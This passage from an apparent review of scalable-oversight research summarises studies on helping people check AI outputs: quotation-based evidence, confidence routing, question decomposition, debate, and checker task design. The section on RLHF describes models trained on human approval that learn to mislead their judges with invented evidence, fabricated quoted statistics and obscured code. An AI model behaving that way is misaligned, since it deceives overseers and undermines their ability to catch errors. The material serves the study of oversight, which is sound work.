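One remedy is to show people the evidence a model found but not its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters had to decide whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Ten groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of this output, or none of it. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. The assistant's verdicts on these sentences were right 60.5% of the time.

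| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the assistant was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also made raters rely on the assistant too much, while a bare verdict did no clear harm. Another group read one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. These raters didn't over-rely on the assistant, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than with no help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

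Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The evidence for this is modest because the researchers tested nine kinds of help, each against no help. Even if all nine had no effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. There is much stronger evidence that showing people reasoning and verdicts together causes over-reliance.

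The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round with more experienced raters, quotations no longer made a clear difference. Accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1% unaided and fell to 70.0% when raters saw everything, including the confidence score.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues chose those 280 sentences because they also wanted to test *routing*, in which the model's verdict stands when its confidence is high and people judge the rest. They had the assistant check each sentence up to 50 times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of several unaided raters was right 80.6% of the time. Having people judge the sentences with confidence of 62% or less, about 15% of the total, raised accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 correct labels.

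Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters saw the search results and quotations, but these raters included some who had taken part before. In the later round, experienced raters brought overall accuracy to 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, though with fewer votes per sentence. Practice may therefore explain much of the extra gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates the results slightly.

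Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained much less from routing in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They recruited more than 420 people to answer questions on tasks ranging from understanding long stories and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than GPT-5-mini alone.

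Routing some questions to people could have improved accuracy only a little, because people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence did not identify those questions well, and in the deception tests it was no better than chance at predicting whether the model was right. On the questions where the model was least confident, unaided people scored 28.4% and the model 37.7%, so giving those questions to people would usually have lowered accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people did better than the model on the cases they received.

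Showing people the model's two most likely answers to these questions, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Small questions written by models and by lawyers

Xu and colleagues also tried decomposition. The model split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, people answered those it was unsure about, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on questions that required a web search, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight sets. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether people saw the model's own answers to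 the smaller questions, so the results don't show whether hiding those answers prevents over-reliance.

On the deception tests, decomposition made no difference. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced small questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Sceptics of decomposition predict this kind of failure.

Small questions worked better when lawyers had written them in advance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court can rule for the plaintiff by default. Staff still have to check that each claim meets the legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them 12 cases each, with ten minutes per case. The students checked seven requirements,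 split into narrow questions such as whether the complaint states the date of the last payment. About half also saw an AI recommendation for each question, with quotations from the court files.

Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about a quarter less time per requirement. The gains were largest where the answer was a fact buried in the case file, which averaged 55 pages. Errors about the balance owed, for example, fell by 62%. This is close to the ideal case for a witness, because the right line takes a long time to find but only seconds to read.

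The assistant also helped students catch plaintiffs who asked for more than their original complaint allowed. Students found 17 of 18 such cases with its help, compared with 11 without it. But they also wrongly rejected slightly more of the valid requests, so accuracy on that requirement barely changed.

It is less clear how much the students added to the assistant. Its recommendations alone were right about 93% of the time, only one percentage point less often than the students who used them. The students caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided students had answered correctly.

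### Debates with human judges

Early studies differed on whether debate helps human judges. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

The judge's access to information partly explains these results. According to Carro and colleagues, the 2022 debates were short and took place without full access to the information. In 2023, the debaters could read the story and the judge could not, so every quotation told the judge something new. A judge who can look up the passage has less need for a debater to quote it. Jain and colleagues conclude from these and later studies that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, and otherwise does little.

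However, the comparison also changed. The single adviser in the 2023 study argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. Always believing a model that gives its own best answer is a much harder baseline to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a modern model.

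In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, the judges lacked expertise in the subjects debated, such as supersonic aircraft, but no text was hidden from them. Each person read one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements. People became more accurate after reading the debate, with a final score of 57.6%. That appears to represent 53 of 92 people answering correctly, when guessing would average 46. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debates corrected some false beliefs, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that they make people more accurate than chance. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

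### Models that have learned to persuade

The advisers and debaters in these experiments had not trained against the people judging them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measures the effect of such training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of.

For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long story. All had experience of reading and answering questions, and many were teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the story and also saw the model's argument. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often both groups accepted wrong answers from the model before and after training.

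| Task and source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. People did not seem to be trying less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs.

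The trained models made wrong answers more convincing. On the stories, they gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including made-up statistics presented as quotations. They also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on running tests. People typically wrote only a few simple tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

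These were small models, and people with more time would probably have caught more of the errors. But the experiment shows that access to the source is not enough when people have no time to read it. It also weakens the case for relying on a checker's record with untrained models, because training can remove the errors the checker knows how to spot.

### Designing the checker's task

Studies partly support showing evidence before verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' study, quotations helped less experienced raters without making them rely too much on the assistant. But those raters never saw a verdict, so the study doesn't show what happens if one appears later. Worledge and colleagues showed recommendations and quotations together and still improved accuracy. In both systems, a program checked that each quotation appeared in the source. That would block invented quotations but not real ones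 chosen to mislead. For the 40-step proof, an annotation team could show steps 9 and 23 to the graduate side by side without saying whether the division is valid.

There is weaker evidence for recording a person's view before showing them the model's. Recchia and colleagues did this with every participant, and people still went along with most of the model's wrong answers in the first experiment. No group skipped this step, so the studies can't show whether it helped. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. The record is useful either way, because it shows how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing the model's. It is less informative when the question is so hard that the person's first view is a guess.

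None of these experiments tested whether planting known errors makes checkers more careful. But planted errors are a good way to measure false acceptance, as Saunders and colleagues did in their study of summaries. If a checker passes 30 of 100 planted errors, the false acceptance rate for errors of that kind is probably between 21% and 39%. The team should also include sound answers, to measure false rejections. The main risk is that planted errors are easier to spot than the ones a trained model makes, which would make the real false acceptance rate higher.

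There is better evidence for taking independent votes from several people than for either of those steps. In Jain and colleagues' study, when raters had quotations, individuals were right about 75% of the time on the 280 uncertain sentences, and a majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Discussion seems to add little. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

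Routing by confidence helps only if people are better than the model on the cases they receive. A team can check this in advance with a sample of uncertain cases whose answers it trusts. People's own confidence may be useful too, though it was a poor guide to accuracy in some other experiments. After reading debates, Carro and colleagues' judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were rated that high, so most cases would need another check.

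Routing also doesn't catch the model's confident mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, the assistant made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that routing would not have sent to a person. A team that uses routing therefore needs people to check a random sample of the confident cases as well.
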